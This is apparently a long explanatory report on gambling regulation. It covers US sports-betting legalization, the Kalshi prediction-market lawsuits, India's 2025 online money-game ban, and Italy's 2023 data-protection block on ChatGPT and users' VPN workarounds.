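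Goss and Mangrum's revenue projections are too high because they apply a 10% tax to everything people deposit, while states tax only what sportsbooks keep. They project almost $1.5 billion a year for California, while Hoffer and Macumber-Rosin, who apply the same rate to estimated sportsbook revenue, project $570 million. The error matters little for comparing states if bettors everywhere lose a similar share of their deposits.

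A second weakness of the simulation affects Missouri more. It treats overdue debt near the border as a cost the state already bears, but the estimated rise in that debt was suspiciously large for the amount of betting. If something else caused part of the rise, legalizing would add more betting debt in Missouri than the simulation assumes, and Missouri's advantage over California would shrink.

The basic incentive doesn't depend on those estimates. Each state compares legalizing with keeping a ban that some residents already get around, so it may legalize even if every state would be better off with a ban. Legalizing then costs its neighbours money. Goss and Mangrum estimate that Illinois would lose $83 million a year if Wisconsin and Missouri legalized, though this figure is also based on deposits. Legalizing also puts residents of the remaining ban states closer to a legal sportsbook. No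 one has shown how many legislatures have acted for this reason.

### Does the revenue slow tighter rules?

In 2026 Colorado lawmakers considered banning proposition bets, which are bets on details such as one player's performance. Researchers have linked these bets to compulsive gambling. The state's betting taxes mostly pay for water projects, and it had a large budget deficit. In April a Senate committee dropped the ban from the bill, reducing the expected loss of tax revenue in the bill's first year from $2.4 million to $800,000, according to The Colorado Sun's *Proposed ban on sports prop bets dies amid state budget woes* (2026).

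Dropping the ban on proposition bets from Colorado's reform bill was forecast to save the state only $1.6 million, or 2.5% of its expected betting tax. The forecast assumed that a quarter of bets were proposition bets and that only a tenth of the people placing them would leave the market. Louisiana forecast that a similar ban would cost it $28.9 million, or 39.2% of its betting tax, according to Legal Sports Report's *Colorado Prop Betting Ban Chopped From Reform Bill*. Colorado lawmakers may have suspected that a ban would cost their state more than forecast.

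Lawmakers faced pressure from the gambling industry's spending as well as the prospect of lost tax revenue. Matt Ball, a sponsor of the gambling addiction bill, said the industry had "drastically outspent" the bill's supporters, according to Axios' *Ban on prop bets cut from gambling addiction bill* (2026). The two pressures are hard to separate because sportsbooks themselves warned lawmakers about the lost revenue.

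Parts of the rest of the bill survived. The version that the Senate sent to the House banned credit-card deposits and limited customers to six deposits a day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Sports Betting Protections* (2026), and both chambers passed the bill in May. That version also required that water projects get at least as much betting money as the year before, as far as the fund allowed. Lehman reports that worries about revenue are also adding to opposition to a much stricter bill in Ohio. Two states are weak evidence for a general pattern, but in both, lawmakers who wanted tighter rules had to respond to concerns that the rules might reduce tax revenue.

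## What regulators could see and control, and how prediction markets went around them

Colorado's legislators could vote on how often a bettor may deposit money because their state licenses the companies that take the deposits. Licensing improved on the old ban most clearly in oversight. Under the ban, regulators outside Nevada saw almost nothing of sports betting. State regulators can now get a great deal of information about it, though they have done little with some of it. Since 2025, fast-growing prediction markets have sold much the same bets across the country without state licences.

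### What a state licence requires

A company that wants to take online bets must first let the regulator investigate its owners and finances. The sportsbook checks each new customer's name and date of birth against identity databases, and software confirms that the customer's phone is inside the state. Missourians who wanted to bet passed this location check by driving across the border. The sportsbook then keeps a dated record of every deposit, bet and withdrawal in the account.

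The sportsbook reports its totals to the state, usually every month, and must tell the regulator about suspicious betting. It must also turn away anyone on the state's self-exclusion list.

A regulator can fine a company that breaks these rules, or suspend or revoke its licence. In 2024 New Jersey fined DraftKings $100,000 for reporting inaccurate betting figures. In 2025 Massachusetts fined it $450,000 for letting customers pay with credit cards, which the state forbids. DraftKings' revenue was about $4.8 billion in 2024, so the larger fine equalled less than an hour of revenue. Losing a licence would hurt far more, but states have rarely taken one away.

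### What the alerts did in the Porter case

Jontay Porter was a little-used player for the Toronto Raptors basketball team. On March 20, 2024, he left a game after about three minutes, saying he felt ill. Someone had placed an $80,000 combination bet with an online sportsbook that Porter would play badly. The bet would have paid $1.1 million, but the sportsbook froze it. The National Basketball Association (NBA) banned Porter for life that April and said that licensed operators and a firm that monitors legal betting had alerted it.

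The alerts stopped a large payout and helped the league identify which player and game to investigate. They did not prevent the manipulation, because Porter had already left the court. They also came after his associates had won money on a January game that he left after about four minutes. Identity checks didn't keep Porter from betting, and the league found that he had placed at least 13 bets on NBA games, worth $54,094, through another person's account. His motive came out in a criminal case, when he pleaded guilty and admitted agreeing to leave games early to clear gambling debts.

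It can also take years for an alert to lead to charges. In March 2023, sportsbooks flagged unusual bets on Terry Rozier, then a guard for the Charlotte Hornets. The NBA investigated and found no violation of its rules. Federal prosecutors charged him in October 2025, and he denied the charges. A league can question a player and ask for his phone, but it can't get a search warrant.

Nevada's sportsbooks noticed strange betting on Arizona State basketball games in 1994, while the federal ban was in force, so legalization does not deserve all the credit for detecting suspicious bets. Licensing in many more states sent far more of these bets through businesses with a duty to report them. It also created some of the opportunity for cheating, because a person can bet $80,000 on a reserve player to do badly only if a sportsbook offers that bet. The NBA's betting partners later stopped taking bets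 that players on short-term or part-time contracts would fall below a given score.

### Where oversight fell short

Each state wrote its own rules. Most set the minimum age at 21, but Kentucky, Wyoming and a few others chose 18. Some states forbid bets on individual college players. Self-exclusion usually applies only within one state, so a person who bars himself from betting there can often open an account in the next.

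The betting records could also help regulators find people in trouble, but states have been slow to use them this way. In 2023 New Jersey told operators to look for warning signs, such as customers who gamble for longer each week or repeatedly bet their balance down to almost nothing. Many states require little beyond a helpline number and tools that customers can choose to use. The companies can read the data when they want to, as the accountant near Detroit found when he kept winning, but they profit from customers who lose steadily.

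Advertising is harder to control, partly for constitutional reasons. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could not stop broadcasters from advertising casinos in Louisiana, where casinos were legal. A state that licenses betting therefore has limited power to keep betting ads off television. It can ban misleading phrases such as "risk-free" and require a helpline number, and several do. National ads also reach viewers in states with no legal betting.

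Two firms, FanDuel and DraftKings, take about 65% of the money bet. Regulators can watch two big companies more easily than fifty small ones, but they have a harder time punishing them. A state that revoked FanDuel's licence would lose a large part of its betting tax and send many customers looking for another app, possibly an offshore one. FanDuel presumably knows this when it negotiates with the state.

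### Better rules or a new ban

In *Losing Big* (2025), the historian Jonathan Cohen blames the way states legalized betting. Legislatures wanted the revenue, relied on the industry for advice, and opened phone betting almost at once without strong protections. He would keep betting legal under much stricter rules. The SAFE Bet Act, which Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2024, would set national minimum standards. It would ban betting advertisements during live sport, limit customers to five deposits a day and forbid credit card deposits.

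Others think no set of rules will be enough. Charles Lehman argues for tighter rules in a 2026 paper on tax revenue, but he was harsher in The Atlantic in 2024, calling legalization a huge mistake. People who want to ban online betting again can point to the studies of credit scores and helpline calls, which found more harm from online betting than from physical sportsbooks. A state could ban the apps, keep the betting counters in its casinos, and lose a fairly small source of revenue.

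The evidence for a new ban is stronger on the harm from online betting than on the effects of a ban. Those studies measured what happened when states opened online betting, and none measured a repeal. People who have learned to bet by phone may move offshore more readily than people who never started. There is also little evidence on how far the strict limits Cohen favors would reduce harm, because few states began with them, and the legislatures that would have to pass them are the ones he blames.

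Both sides also assume that a state decides what its residents can bet on. That was a safe assumption until early 2025.

### How a sports bet became a federal contract

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. For example, if a contract pays $1 when a certain football team wins, one trader might buy the "yes" side for 60 cents and another the "no" side for 40 cents, and whoever is right collects the dollar. Traders set the price, and the exchange earns fees. But Kalshi, the New York company at the centre of the legal fight, sometimes takes part in the trades itself, according to law professor Steve Vladeck (Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

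For the customer, buying a sports contract on a prediction market is very close to placing a sports bet. Under Kalshi's 2025 fee formula, a trader who bought a contract for 50 cents paid a fee of about 1.75 cents and had to be right 51.75% of the time to break even, compared with 52.4% for the standard sportsbook bet of $110 to win $100.

Legally, though, the contract may be a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on something else. The standard example, also used in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), is a promise to deliver wheat at a set price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these contracts nationally. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress also put it in charge of swaps and defined them broadly enough to include some payments that depend on whether an event occurs. If a contract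 on a football game is a swap, the CFTC may be the only body that can regulate it.

An exchange needs the CFTC's approval to open, so Kalshi holds a kind of licence. But once open, it can list a new contract by certifying that the contract complies with the law, without waiting for the agency to agree. Congress gave the CFTC power to block contracts that involve gaming if they are against the public interest, and in 2024 the agency proposed to use that power against whole categories of event contracts.

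Kalshi began offering sports contracts nationwide in January 2025, and the CFTC, under new leadership, let them trade. The agency formally dropped the 2024 proposal in February 2026. Its chairman, Michael Selig, called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation" by the previous administration, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal* (2026).

### The states go to court

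State regulators sent Kalshi cease-and-desist letters, much as they had with Bovada, objecting that it was taking sports bets without a licence and from people under 21. Unlike Bovada, Kalshi sued. New Jersey later asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, and quoted advertising in which Kalshi called itself "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states" (Front Office Sports (2026)).

The states also rely on the 2018 Supreme Court ruling that let them legalize sports betting. According to Fortune (2026), they argue that the CFTC is taking away the power the ruling gave back to them. But the ruling left Congress free to regulate sports gambling directly, so the dispute depends on whether Congress did that when it defined a swap.

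Federal trial judges disagreed from the start. Those in Tennessee and Arizona blocked the states from enforcing their gambling laws against exchanges like Kalshi, while those in Maryland and Ohio refused to, as Ifrah Law's *In the Market for Judicial Review* (2026) records. The appeals courts then split:

| Court | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit (New Jersey) | April 2026 | For Kalshi, 2–1 |
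| Ninth Circuit (Nevada) | August 28, 2026 | For the state, unanimous |
| Fourth Circuit (Maryland) | November 17, 2026 | For the state, 2–1 |

Another appeals court has also ruled against Kalshi, so the count stands at three to one for the states.

The Third Circuit found that the contracts are probably swaps and that federal law therefore displaces state gambling law (Finance Magnates' *Federal Courts Now Disagree on Kalshi’s Sports Contracts*). The statute's wording could lead to that conclusion because the contracts pay out on games, and games have economic consequences. For example, a team's defeat in the playoffs costs nearby hotels and bars money.

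The Ninth Circuit thought this far too literal. According to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, the judges accepted that a broad reading of the definition could cover these contracts, but reasoned that swaps exist to transfer a financial risk that somebody already has. A farmer who sells wheat in advance, for example, is protected if the price falls. Most people who buy a contract on a football game have nothing at stake until they buy it. The owner of a bar beside the stadium might be an exception, but few of Kalshi's customers can be in that position.

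The two judges in the Fourth Circuit majority ruled against Kalshi for different reasons, and the dissenting judge agreed with Kalshi that the contracts are swaps (Raymond (2026), in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). Judge Roger Gregory wrote that "Congress knows how to displace traditional state police powers" when it wants to. This seems to be the states' best argument. Gambling has been a matter for the states for most of American history, and it would be odd for Congress to have legalized sports betting nationwide in a law about the financial crisis while its own ban on state-authorized betting was still in force.

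Several of these rulings decided only whether Kalshi was likely to win, because the company had asked for protection while its lawsuits continued. Delay helps Kalshi whether or not it eventually wins, since it can keep selling sports contracts in the meantime. In April the gaming lawyer Daniel Wallach told Fortune (2026) that prediction market companies aimed to sue in as many circuits as possible "to expand the runway". Three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court by early November.

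Utah and New York have gone further. Utah, which bans gambling, charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies in late October. Two federal judges have declined to protect the company from New York's enforcement case. That case now goes to a state judge, who is considering an order that could apply outside New York (ReadWrite's *CFTC loses second bid to shield Kalshi* (2026)).

### The federal regulator takes Kalshi's side

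The CFTC agrees with Kalshi that states have no authority over prediction markets. It sued Utah the day before the state filed its charges. In October it proposed adding event contracts to its definition of a swap and issued a rule, effective immediately, that excludes licensed sportsbooks from that definition (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*).

The agency needs that exception because federal law requires ordinary customers to trade swaps on a registered exchange. If a bet on a football game is a swap, FanDuel's whole business in New York might be illegal. With the exception, two nearly identical bets on one game fall under different laws depending on who sells them. The rules may not settle much, because since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

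Critics say the CFTC has become a promoter of the industry. In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Lawfare, 2026), Reed Shaw accuses "industry-friendly regulators" of misapplying the law to avoid using their own powers. In June the agency proposed a test for which event contracts are against the public interest. Addiction counsellors, state regulators, casino lobbyists and some sports leagues had wanted the agency to go much further, and some critics had asked for a minimum age of 21 (KVIA).

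The CFTC has tightened some rules since. Until now, an exchange had to give the agency data identifying a trader only if it already kept that data. That made sense when customers traded through brokers, who also had to report, but not when millions of people trade directly on a phone (DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*). A rule the agency completed in November requires exchanges to collect the information, and new reporting starts on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova (2026), *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This month the agency also proposed limits on marketing and customer incentives in retail trading (Mitic (2026), *CFTC Proposes Tighter Rules for Prediction Market Trading*).

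The exchanges catch some cheating themselves. Kalshi flagged suspicious trades linked to the president's State of the Union address in February, and federal authorities were reportedly investigating a former congressman over them (The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*). Licensed sportsbooks played roughly the same role in Porter's case. But most federal work on customer data is about this kind of inside information, and much less is about people losing more than they can afford.

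### The same bet under two regulators

| | Licensed sportsbook | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | From each state | One federal approval |
| Usual minimum age | 21 | 18 |
| State self-exclusion list | Must obey it | State can't enforce it if federal law prevails |
| State betting tax | 6.75% to 51% of revenue in most states | None in most states; operators claim exemption |

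A 20-year-old in New Jersey can't open a FanDuel account but can buy a Kalshi contract on the same game. Kalshi can also list games involving the state's own college teams, which New Jersey doesn't allow its sportsbooks to do. New York collects $51 when a bettor loses $100 to a sportsbook, but no betting tax when a bettor pays $100 in fees to an exchange.

Trading on prediction markets passed $25 billion in March 2026, according to LexBlog, while licensed sportsbooks take about $14 billion in bets in an average month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the trading total includes elections and other subjects and counts a contract three times if it changes hands three times before a game. Some exchanges also count each contract at the full dollar it pays out, even if the buyer staked 60 cents and the other side staked 40, whereas a sportsbook's handle includes only the customers'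 bets. The trading total also doesn't show how many traders used to bet with a sportsbook. Still, investors recently valued Kalshi at $40 billion, so they evidently expect the business to last.

A licence gives a regulator power over a company because the company needs it to reach customers. If the company can reach them with nearly the same product under another regulator, each new state rule makes switching more attractive, and the threat of losing the licence matters much less. In November 2025, for example, Nevada's gambling regulator told FanDuel and DraftKings that offering sports contracts was incompatible with working in the state's gambling industry. Both companies left that industry, and a month later they opened prediction markets elsewhere.

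Sportsbook companies have generally kept their state licences, and they opened their sports contracts mainly in states where they couldn't run a sportsbook. But the option of offering contracts under federal rules limits what Colorado or Ohio can demand of them. It also weakens bans. Utah, which has never licensed any gambling, now has to prosecute a company that a federal agency is defending. If the Supreme Court sides with the states, they will regain that control. If it sides with Kalshi, the age limits, deposit caps and taxes that states wrote for sportsbooks will apply only to companies that still choose to be sportsbooks, unless Congress changes the law.

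## India's 2025 ban on online money games

India is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government closes a legal online gambling market. In August 2025 its Parliament banned all online games played for money, and the main legal companies soon stopped taking stakes. They had mostly offered card games, such as rummy, and fantasy cricket, in which customers pick a team of real players and win or lose based on how those players perform. The legal market was worth $2.3 billion in 2024, according to Business Today's *Real-money gaming ban backfires?* (2026).

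These companies could operate openly because Indian courts had long distinguished games of skill from games of chance. Betting was a crime in most states, but a company could argue that rummy players were using skill and therefore not betting.

### What the Act forbids

*The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (India Code, 2025) ends the distinction between games of skill and games of chance. It defines an online money game as any game, whether based on skill, chance or both, that people pay, deposit money or stake something else of value to play in the hope of winning money. The Act bans anyone, including companies abroad, from offering such games to people in India, advertising them or processing payments for them.

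Two kinds of game remain legal. Organised e-sports competitions can charge an entry fee and award prizes, as long as nobody bets on them. Social games can charge a subscription but can't pay out winnings.

Anyone who offers a money game or handles the payments faces up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000), or both. Advertisers face at most two years and half that fine. A second conviction for offering games or handling payments brings at least three years in prison. A company's managers are liable too, unless they prove they didn't know of the offence or took proper care to prevent it. Players face no penalty, although the Act's opening lines list participation among the things it is meant to prohibit.

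### The market closed before the ban took effect

Parliament passed the Act on August 21, 2025, but the government did not bring it into force until May 1, 2026. The May date comes from the official text and is consistent with *Five months on, PROGA remains unnotified* (Fazal, 2026), which reported in January that the law was not yet in force. Some accounts give October 2025 instead. Several prominent platforms stopped offering cash games before the law took effect, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates.

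A company with offices, staff and bank accounts in India had little to gain by continuing to offer money games until the police could arrest its managers, while an offshore operator had much less to lose. So for eight months, the companies most willing to obey the law were gone, but the new penalties did not yet apply to anyone. Nearly all the evidence on how players responded comes from those months, so it shows what people did when legal sites closed, but much less about what happens when police and banks enforce the ban.

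### Blocking sites and payments

The government blocks gambling sites by ordering internet providers to cut off access. By March 2026 it had blocked about 8,400 sites, about 4,900 of them since Parliament passed the Act, according to the Nagaland newspaper Eastern Mirror. One round that month covered 300 sports betting sites, online casinos and number-betting networks, according to Rediff's *India Cracks Down on Illegal Online Gambling, Blocking 300 Websites and Apps* (2026). Officials must have used older powers for these blocks, since the Act was not yet in force.

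Blocked operators can reopen at a new address, such as one ending in ".bet" instead of ".com", and many keep spare addresses ready. In August 2026 a lawyer for a campaign group told India's Supreme Court that the group had listed 2,000 apps still offering betting and gambling in India, according to Telangana Today's *Supreme Court to hear challenges against Online Gaming Act* (2026). The group wants the government to act against gambling apps that pose as social games or e-sports. The number of blocked sites therefore measures official effort, but it is a poor guide to how easily people can still gamble.

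Officials have also blocked sites without checking that the court orders they acted on were genuine. In July and September 2026, the telecommunications department ordered providers to block 129 betting sites based on two forged High Court orders. Reuters discovered the forgeries, according to Daily Pioneer's *India blocked 129 betting sites on two forged high court orders*. The first order arrived by email on a Sunday evening, and the department ordered the blocks two days later. The second had a QR code of the kind used to prove a document genuine, but it led to a web page showing only a case number. Hindustan Times' *India probes website blocks based on forged court orders; police seek logs* (2026) reported an official inquiry. Nobody has established who made the documents. The sites offered illegal gambling, so these blocks probably did little damage, but a forged order could also get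 a lawful site blocked. In a separate case, Delhi police are investigating forged notices that sought to block the X accounts of two civil rights groups.

Payments may be a better place to apply pressure. American prosecutors did the most damage to offshore poker sites by going after their banking, and offshore operators serving India also depend on Indian banks. In a survey of players in and around Delhi, the most common way to pay an offshore site was a transfer to a merchant account over the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's main payment network, followed by direct bank transfer. But the survey was done in November 2025, six months before the ban on handling such payments took effect. Nobody has yet shown whether banks have since stopped the transfers, and this is probably the most important open question about the Indian ban.

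### The surveys of former players

That survey was the first of three by CUTS International, a research and advocacy group based in Jaipur. It covered 3,000 adults who had played for money online before September 1, 2025. By then, most large platforms had stopped taking payments. *Behavioural Reallocation after the Online Gaming Ban* (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2026) combines the results of all three surveys.

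| Region | Survey date | Used offshore sites before | Used offshore sites after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi region | November 2025 | 68.3% | 82.0% |
| Tamil Nadu | December 2025 | 67.8% | 83.0% |
| Maharashtra | January 2026 | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| All three | | 67.6% | 85.6% |

Banerjee and Banerjee suggest that Maharashtra's larger jump may partly reflect its older and richer respondents. They also surveyed Maharashtra last, so people there had two more months than people in Delhi to find an offshore site.

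MediaNama's *Offshore Betting Platform Usage Increased Nearly 14% After Online Gambling Ban* (2026) reports that 24.7% of all Delhi respondents took up offshore sites after the ban and 11.0% gave them up. Nearly four in five of those who had used only Indian platforms went offshore, and about one in six of those already offshore stopped using offshore sites. The share of offshore users who played every day rose from 3.4% to 42.3%, and the share whose sessions lasted more than two hours rose from 3.4% to 44%. Nobody reported spending over 10,000 rupees a month (a little over $100) before the ban, but 13.5% did afterwards.

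These increases don't show that people gambled more. Before the ban, most heavy play took place on Indian platforms. The daily-play figures compare only offshore play before and after the ban, and the spending figures seem to do the same. Someone who played rummy on an Indian app every day and visited an offshore site once a month would count as an occasional offshore player before the ban. If he then played offshore three days a week, the survey would record a large rise, although he was playing less than half as often. The data therefore aren't enough to support MediaNama's conclusion that the ban reshaped real-money gaming rather than reducing it.

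The results also depend on who was surveyed. CUTS found respondents through referrals from other players, deliberate selection and a database from its earlier research on online gamers. People who still gamble tend to know others who do, and people who have quit have less reason to answer. Two-thirds of the sample already used offshore sites while Indian ones were open, which may be much higher than the share among ordinary rummy players. Banerjee and Banerjee warn against treating the sample as representative of the country. Their statistical test showed that the shift offshore was too large to be chance, but it can't correct for how the sample was chosen.

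Respondents had to remember their habits from months earlier, and nobody could check their answers against the offshore sites' records. Some of the Delhi results are also oddly neat. Before the ban, 3.4% played daily, 3.4% had sessions of more than two hours and 3.4% played more than five sessions a day. After it, 3.7% chose the lowest answer on each of those three questions. The same few people may have given the top or bottom answer every time, but survey answers are rarely so consistent.

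The surveys also covered only people who had already played, so they can't show how many others a ban keeps from starting. They included few poor people, and the largest group came from households earning 100,000 to 199,999 rupees a month. The Act's preamble names the young and the economically disadvantaged as particular concerns, and these groups may have responded differently to the ban.

MSL, a communications consultancy, supported the project. Consultancies usually work for clients, but the report's acknowledgement lists none, so it is unclear whether anyone with a stake in gambling funded the work. That is a reason to read the conclusions with some care, though the problems with the sample would be just as serious whoever had paid.

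### Signs that many people stopped

Payment data suggest the opposite. Gaming payments over UPI fell by about 26% in August 2025, although Parliament passed the ban only on the 21st. If players would otherwise have spent evenly through the month, stopping all payments for the last ten of its 31 days would have reduced the total by about 32%. A 26% drop is therefore consistent with payments falling by roughly 80% in those ten days.

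The August figure shows that the legal trade collapsed, but not that gambling fell by 80%. An offshore site that collects money through a merchant account in another business's name would not appear among gaming payments, and Indian tax investigators had already frozen hundreds of such accounts before the ban. The figure doesn't measure how much of the money came back under other labels.

Lumikai, an investment fund that specialises in games and digital media, estimated that roughly one in three players may have moved to offshore betting sites, according to Business Today. The estimate is based on a research firm's tracking of phone use by about 100,000 people. Tracking avoids the problems of memory and referral, but the signals are indirect. For example, former players opened Opera, a browser that can disguise a user's location, on 46 days in the last quarter of 2025, up from 26 in the previous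 quarter. They used it for only 1.4 minutes on each of those days, which is short for a gambling session, and people open browsers for many reasons. Lumikai also found that visits to the five largest offshore sites rose until at least January 2026.

Former players also increased their daily use of music streaming by 43%, of very short video dramas by 40% and of social media by 24%. Their average time on games without cash stakes rose from 62 to 66 minutes a day. If the one-in-three estimate is about right, most people who lost their legal app did not replace it with an illegal one.

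Neither Lumikai nor CUTS had a comparison group, because India's companies closed nationwide at about the same time. Researchers might still be able to use states where companies had already pulled out because of local laws as a comparison, since the ban had less legal play to end there.

### Fewer players, each in more danger

The one-in-three estimate and the alarming Delhi figures could both be right, because total harm, as in the earlier comparison, is the amount of play multiplied by the harm each unit does. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 people each play one unit a month on legal sites, and each unit does one unit of harm. A ban closes the sites, 600 people stop and 300 move offshore, where each unit of play does twice the harm because nobody enforces limits or makes the site pay disputed wins. The last column assumes that those who moved also play twice as much.

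| | Before the ban | After, same play per person | After, double play per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| Units of play | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| Harm per unit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm per remaining player | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total harm | 900 | 600 | 1,200 |

In the middle column, play falls by two-thirds and total harm by a third, but each remaining player suffers twice as much harm as before. In the last column, play is a third lower than before the ban, but total harm is a third higher.

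If one player in three moves to offshore sites, total harm rises only if those players suffer, on average, more than three times as much harm as before. If nearly four in five move, as happened among Delhi respondents who had used only Indian sites, the threshold falls to about 1.3 times. Whether India's ban reduced total harm therefore depends on the share of players who moved and how much more harm they now suffer. Estimates of that share range from a third to nearly four-fifths, and nobody has measured the change in harm.

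### The government's reasons and the critics' case

The government thinks the legal companies themselves were doing the damage. The Act's preamble says that online money games cause financial ruin, particularly among young and poor people, and that operators use addictive algorithms, bots and undisclosed agents against their customers. It also links the industry to fraud, money laundering and sometimes terrorist financing, and criticizes the celebrity advertising that drew people in.

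The CUTS figures give this position some support, though CUTS doesn't dwell on it. Two-thirds of the respondents were using offshore sites even when legal ones were available. They may have wanted bets that Indian companies didn't offer, or legal play may have led them offshore. American researchers have been unable to settle the same question. The ban also closed one of the best outlets for advertising money games. Money-gaming companies could not take part commercially in the 2026 season of the Indian Premier League, the country's biggest cricket competition, according to Outlook Respawn's *Supreme Court Hearing Could Change India's RMG Landscape* (2026).

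Critics argue that the ban gives the least protection to the people who need it most, because customers who keep gambling now have nobody in India to complain to when a site withholds their winnings, and no limits except those they set themselves. Banerjee and Banerjee would rather bring operators under Indian supervision, with identity checks, clear displays of losses and a way for players to exclude themselves. Industry groups also point to lost jobs, investment and tax revenue. Gaming companies argue that a blanket ban is disproportionate because it treats skilled rummy players like people betting on roulette.

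Before 2025, however, India had no national licensing system like the one the critics propose. Nagaland, Sikkim and Meghalaya licensed online games of skill, while Tamil Nadu and Karnataka tried to ban or restrict games for money. India's experience shows what can happen when a government closes a large, loosely supervised market. A country that closes a strictly licensed market might lose more protection.

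### The new regulator and the Supreme Court

The Act and its rules took effect in May, and the rules created the Online Gaming Authority of India. The authority decides whether a game is a forbidden money game or a permitted one, and registers social games and e-sports, according to the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY, 2026). By September 1 it had registered no games (Tupikova, 2026, *India's Gaming Authority Has Registered No Games Since May, the Ministry Says*). In October lawyers were still unsure what counted as a game, who had to comply and how e-sports would gain recognition (iGB, 2026, *Does the PROG Act & Rules 2026 deliver a clear reset*).

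Gaming companies challenged the Act in several High Courts, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court took over all the cases. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*, the companies argue that the ban violates their constitutional freedom to carry on a trade, and that Parliament had no power to pass it because the constitution leaves betting and gambling to the states. In August 2026 the Court agreed to a final hearing and told both sides to complete their written arguments, but it has not yet ruled.

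The Court has already weakened the companies' first argument. On May 27, 2026, it upheld Tamil Nadu's and Karnataka's power to ban online games played for money and held that nobody has a constitutional right to run a betting business, even on games of skill. "The stake is the test, not the skill," the sports lawyer Aahna Mehrotra said in ThePrint's *What SC order backing retrospective GST means for legal challenge* (2026). *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the Court dismissed petitions to reconsider the ruling.

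But the same ruling may have strengthened the companies' second argument. The judges stressed that gambling is a matter for the states and that moving a game online does not change what it is. The national government says it is regulating online activity in the public interest, a position Mehrotra thinks has become harder to defend. Its legal position on this point is therefore weaker than that of the US federal government, which can regulate sports betting directly.

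A court victory might not bring the companies back. In May the Court also upheld a 28% tax on the full amount that players staked, and applied it to past years. A company that kept 10 rupees of every 100 staked would owe 28 rupees in tax. The back taxes come to about 2.5 trillion rupees, far more than the industry's cash reserves. Any state could still impose its own ban.

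## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT and use in countries without access

Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023 in a dispute over personal data. The case differs from a gambling ban because most uses of the chatbot, such as drafting letters or fixing code, were harmless, and the regulator did not object to them.

On March 20, 2023, a ChatGPT bug exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the news agency AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against ChatGPT's American developer, OpenAI. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, had not told people it was doing so, and did not check users' ages.

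The order required OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It did not ban the chatbot outright, but a chatbot can't run without processing its users' data. OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Legal Observations, a European newsletter on media law. Offshore sportsbooks have generally ignored orders like this for as long as they could, but OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

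### Reopening on conditions

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5 and asked it to lift the order. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by April 30. These included publishing a notice explaining how it used personal data for training and letting people object to that use, even if they had never opened ChatGPT. OpenAI also had to correct false statements about a person or, if that was technically impossible, erase the data. Italian users had to declare that they were adults. The other two conditions were a plan for proper age checks, to start by September 30, and a public information campaign.

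ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. The Garante had suspended its order without revoking it, and could act again if OpenAI didn't meet its conditions. This arrangement was close to a licence, but no other chatbot company needed permission to launch in Italy, and the Garante never tested what the model could do. ChatGPT's first age check was much weaker than a sportsbook's because it relied on the age users typed in.

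The Garante had less success punishing OpenAI for past conduct. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. The judgment rested almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

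### What programmers did during the block

The block was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours. They used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a software release in the first two working days of the block, but the effect disappeared after that. Other Italian users showed no such drop, and broader measures of activity did not clearly change in either group.

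The 50% drop was small in absolute terms, at roughly two dozen releases over two days. The Italian sample had about 960 programmers, who normally published a release on only about 2.4% of days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think output recovered because Italians found ways around the block. They looked at Google searches for VPNs and at use of Tor, a network that, like a VPN, hides a user's location. On the first working day after the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected from the trend in other EU countries, on an index from 0 to 100. The average gap over the working week was 21 points. The number of people using one kind of Tor connection rose by about 9%, while the number using the standard kind hardly changed.

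Many Italians looked for a way to keep using ChatGPT, but nobody knows how many found one. The search index is relative to Italy's own peak and gives no head count, and the researchers had no daily data on VPN use. Searches faded within days, as they would have whether people had succeeded or given up. Anyone who got through reached the same ChatGPT from the same company, whereas a bettor who goes offshore ends up with a different supplier, which may refuse to pay out.

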